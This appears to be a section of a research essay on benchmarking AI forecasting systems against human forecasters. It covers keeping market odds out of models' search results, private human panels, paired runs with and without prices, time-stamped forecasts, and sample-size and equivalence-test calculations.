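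The team running the test should search for public forecasts on related questions, not only identically worded ones. For example, if a market gives an event a 40% chance of happening by June, the chance that it happens by September must be at least about 40%. A sensible rule would be to discard any question whose probability can be usefully estimated from a public forecast on a different question. The team should repeat the search on the day forecasts are due, in case a platform has opened a relevant market since.

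Writing good questions is harder than searching for matches. Paleka and colleagues found that one dataset, generated automatically from news reports of events that had already happened, consisted mostly of questions nobody would have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly. A live test avoids this problem because the question writers don't know the outcomes either. FABench is a backtest, and its makers acknowledge that the question writers could see the outcomes of some questions.

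Screening also can't remove every human forecast. Finance and economics account for 142 of FABench's 287 questions (the 254 plus 33 taken directly from Polymarket), and analysts publish estimates of company earnings and economic growth. These estimates are human forecasts of the same events, even though they aren't probabilities. Excluding such questions would remove much of what people pay forecasters to predict. It seems better to keep them, label them and report scores on them separately.

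### A private human panel

If a question has no crowd forecast, the team has to collect human forecasts itself and keep them hidden from the system. Metaculus has done this with a hidden panel of Pros, so it is practical. The panel and the system should submit their forecasts at about the same time, so that neither has more recent news than the other. Collecting forecasts this way is probably the most expensive control, because good forecasters have to be paid for every question.

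The human forecasters and the models should also have the same sources. In Prophet Arena, the live benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), every model gets the same background material for each event. A team could give its human forecasters that material too, or the same restricted search tool that the models use. It would have to ask them not to consult AI models, or at least to report when they did.

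Panel members would still remember any odds they had seen the week before, though this matters less if nobody has traded the question. A bigger problem is that professionals may do worse with an unfamiliar search tool than with their usual methods, which would make the system look better by comparison. Comparing the panel with a second, unrestricted one would measure that effect but roughly double the cost.

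### Logging and removing odds

Even on untraded questions, a search can return someone's forecast of a related event. The team should log everything the system reads and save the text, because web pages may change later. FABench logs every page its filter reviews, along with the filter's decision, and its full research records take up more than 100 gigabytes. Its makers also replaced the OpenAI and Anthropic models' built-in search with their own tools, which kept the models from searching outside the log.

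A log lets other researchers count how often the system saw a human forecast, but it doesn't prevent the system from seeing one. It also doesn't show what the model learned in training, so a team would still need the memory test described earlier or questions that arose only after the model's release.

The simplest way to remove odds is to block the platforms that publish them. FABench blocks 14 prediction-market domains and checks each address again after any redirect. This makes it less likely that its agents matched Polymarket by reading its prices. However, the language model that screens the remaining pages checks only whether they contain information from after the forecast date, so an earlier article that quoted Polymarket's odds would pass.

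The price filter in Tao and colleagues' ForecastGym targets only the question's own market price. A thorough filter would block the platforms and then search the remaining text for market prices, betting odds, probabilities implied by futures, and forecasts by named people.

Such a filter probably needs the question to identify which event a phrase like "a 12-to-1 long shot" refers to. FABench hides both the question and the answer from its filter, as does *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for backtests. This is sensible in a backtest, because a filter given the answer might remove the misleading articles and leave the helpful ones. A live test has no answer yet, so its filter can safely use the question.

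The team then has to measure what gets past the filter. Ma and colleagues audited the search results that passed their filter and found that 1.37% still contained information from after the cutoff. Each forecast could draw on up to 20 results, five from each of four searches. If the leaks were spread independently, about 24% of forecasts that used all 20 would include at least one (1 − 0.9863²⁰). The audit looked for leaked outcomes, but the same calculation applies to leaked odds, so a team should report the share of questions affected as well as the share of pages.

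People should read a random sample of the pages that passed the filter. The researchers could also plant pages containing known odds and count how many the filter catches. El Lahib and colleagues warn that their audit used the same model as judge and forecaster, so the model might have misread a page the same way in both roles. They recommend judges from different models. FABench reran its filter with more reasoning on 3,087 pages, and it made the same decision on 95.7% of them. This is good evidence that the filter is consistent, but both runs used the same model and would share its systematic errors.

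Automatic filtering is fairly cheap. The page reviews for all of FABench's runs cost about $1,200. Checking a sample by hand would add to the cost. Some odds would still get through the filter, so the team should publish the filter's miss rate.

### Paired runs and a public record

The team should also run the system with and without human forecasts. This requires a second set of questions that have market prices, because untraded questions have no price to show the system. The team should run the system on these questions with ordinary search, with filtered search, and with the market price in the prompt, all at the same time. These runs need more computing but no extra human forecasters.

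Search and prices can partly replace each other, so a single comparison may mislead. According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Alur and colleagues found that giving the market price to a model without search closed about 42% of its gap to a model that could search freely. A team that only switched search off couldn't tell how much of the lost accuracy came from losing news and how much from losing prices.

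Filtering has a similar problem, because an article that quotes odds usually contains reporting too. If the score drops after the filter removes such articles, the missing reporting may be the reason. To check, the team could add a run that removes the same number of equally relevant articles without odds. If the score drops just as much, the odds probably weren't important. The filter could instead cut only the sentences that quote odds, but the remaining text might still reveal what traders expected, for example by mentioning that a court ruling stunned them.

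Some evidence suggests that hiding prices removes little other information a model needs. Tao and colleagues looked for public facts that would have improved their models' worst forecasts, and they also searched the results that their price filter had hidden. Most of the missing facts were not in those results. But the questions were mainly about sports and culture. For an interest-rate decision, the futures price may be the most informative item in the news. A test of independent skill has to hide that price, but the resulting score would understate how useful the system is in practice.

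For questions with market prices, the team should publish the copying baseline, using the price at the moment the system submitted its forecast. Untraded questions need another simple baseline, such as always forecasting the overall share of Yes answers, which can be a strong one. In an earlier FABench set of 300 Polymarket questions, only 22% resolved Yes, and a constant forecast of 22% would have had a Brier Index of 58.4. Three models with access to an archive of news and Wikipedia scored between 61.4 and 62.0.

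Finally, the team should release time-stamped forecasts, so that nobody can change them or quietly drop the bad ones. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a way to do this without showing forecasts to rivals early. Each system first publishes a hash, a short code calculated from its forecasts and a secret number. Nobody can work out the forecasts from the code. After the deadline, the system reveals the forecasts and the number, and anyone can recalculate the code to check that the forecasts haven't changed. *TS-Arena* (2025) applies a simpler version of the principle to energy data by accepting forecasts only before the data exist.

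Time-stamping a forecast costs very little, but the time stamp shows only when a system made the forecast, not how. Foresight Arena's sample agent has a tool that looks up recent market prices, so a good score would be evidence that the agent can add information to those prices, not that it can forecast well without them. Anyone can register, so a developer could enter 20 agents and advertise the best one. Organisers should make developers declare all their entries in advance. Foresight Arena's published results so far come from simulations, so they don't show how real models perform.

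### Are untraded questions too unusual?

A test that uses only questions without a market might not measure how well a system forecasts the events people care about. People open markets on elections, wars and interest rates because they care about them, so a team that discards every question with a market may be left with obscure events and routine statistics. Only 15 of FABench's 287 questions are about geopolitics. A system that is excellent at predicting inflation figures could still be poor at predicting coups.

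Questions traded on prediction markets aren't a representative sample of the questions that matter. Tao and colleagues screened 6,754 candidate markets, and sports made up 95.5% of those from Polymarket and 92.2% of those from Kalshi. Paleka and colleagues mention that Manifold has many personal questions, such as "Will I go to the gym today?" Researchers who build a benchmark from these platforms therefore have to choose its questions carefully.

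One way to avoid the problem is to collect forecasts before any platform lists the questions. If a court makes an unexpected ruling in the morning, a team could write questions about its consequences and collect forecasts from the model and a human panel by the afternoon. Some of those questions would later attract markets, which would show that people cared about them. The panel would have to be available at short notice, and prices on older, related markets could still give the model some information about human forecasts.

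Companies and government departments could also supply their own private questions, like the earlier one about a supplier's delivery. But they may not want to publish the questions or answers, in which case outsiders couldn't check the results.

A team could also compare the system with its human panel on both traded and untraded questions, matched by subject, deadline and the panel's confidence. If the system did as well as the panel on traded questions but much worse on untraded ones, access to human forecasts would be a likely explanation. If the gap was the same on both, there would be much less reason to suspect copying.

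### How many questions?

Metaculus's spring 2026 contest shows how large such a test would have to be. Over 99 questions, the bot team scored an average of 1.25 points per question below the Pros, with a 95% confidence interval of ±3.62 points. That margin is about 1.98 standard errors, so the standard error was about 1.82 points. Multiplying by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points for the gap between the teams on individual questions.

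To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of *d* points at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 18.15 / d)²

questions. The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 raises the chance of passing it to 80%. For a gap of 1.25 points, *n* is about 1,650. At 99 questions per contest and three contests a year, that would take more than five years.

With only 99 questions, a true gap of 1.25 points would produce a statistically significant result about one time in ten, so Metaculus's failure to find one is poor evidence that the gap is zero. Metaculus warns that the result "should not be confused with a tie".

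To support a claim of equality, a team needs an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The team chooses a margin ε, starts from the assumption that the true gap is at least that large, and has to show otherwise. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) sets out the standard method, which uses two one-sided tests. If *D* is the measured gap and SE its standard error, both of these must hold at the 5% level:

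(D + ε) / SE > 1.645 and (D − ε) / SE < −1.645.

The first test rules out the system being worse by ε or more, and the second rules out its being better by ε or more. Both tests pass when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −ε and ε.

A team has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise it could choose one that gives the answer it wants. The spring contest's 90% interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8, so the bots would pass with a margin of five points but fail with a margin of four. The summer result was closer to zero, but its 90% interval was wider, roughly −5.6 to 5.0, so the bots would fail even with a margin of five.

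A five-point margin is also rather generous. It is roughly the average penalty for forecasting 60% when the right forecast is 75%. A reasonable margin would be well below a difference that people already treat as important. In ForecastBench's first round, the public and the superforecasters were 0.025 Brier points apart, so a margin of 0.01 would be defensible there, but Schoenegger and colleagues' 0.081 would not.

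The next table gives the approximate number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing, using the spring contest's standard deviation.

| Margin (points) | If the two sides are exactly equal | If the bots are really 1.25 points behind |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 140 |
| 3 | 310 | 670 |
| 2 | 710 | 3,620 |

Failing an equivalence test doesn't show that two forecasters differ. In a simulation from *AltRA-Test* (2026), a paper on testing whether language models can replace human annotators, models that were equal to the humans passed the equivalence test only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300. A team that claims only that its system is no worse than the humans can run a non-inferiority test, which uses just the first of the two inequalities and needs about 28% fewer questions when the system and the humans are equal.

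None of this removes the need to keep human forecasts out, because copying is the easiest way to pass an equivalence test. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that if an event's true chance is *q*, the difference in Brier score between a forecast *p* and a market price *b* has a variance of

4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

A system that copied the human baseline exactly would pass with any margin, because *p* would equal *b* on every question and the variance would be zero.

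The formula also implies that a stricter test will need more questions. A system that can't see human forecasts will probably produce forecasts further from the panel's, which makes the difference in scores noisier. In the second quarter of 2025, when the bots were much weaker, the standard deviation in Metaculus's contest was about 42, compared with 18 in the calculation above. At that level, every number in the table would be about five times as large.

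Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a test of whether a system adds information to the market price needs about 350 questions to detect an edge of 0.02 Brier points over the market, and 1,392 to detect an edge of 0.01. They assume that the system's forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 percentage points and that the events have probabilities near 50%.

All these calculations treat questions as independent. Ten questions about one election provide much less information than ten about unrelated events, so Tao and colleagues allow only one question per event. Paleka and colleagues also recommend testing over several separate periods, since one surprise can affect many answers.

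### Minimum controls for each claim

| Claim | Minimum controls |
|---|---|
| The system's output is as accurate as a named human group's | Live questions; time-stamped forecasts from both sides on the same questions and dates; a published copying baseline; an equivalence test with the margin fixed in advance |
| The system has independent skill at that group's level | Live questions with no close public match; a private human panel with the same sources; a full log; odds removed from search results, with a measured miss rate; time-stamped forecasts; an equivalence test with the margin fixed in advance |
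| The system's accuracy doesn't depend on human forecasts | Traded questions; simultaneous runs with and without prices and quoted odds; a further run that removes comparable articles without odds; a full log |
| The system adds information to the crowd forecast | Live questions; time-stamped forecasts; the crowd forecast supplied openly and recorded at the moment of submission; prices from other markets; a regression that includes all of these; several hundred questions or more |
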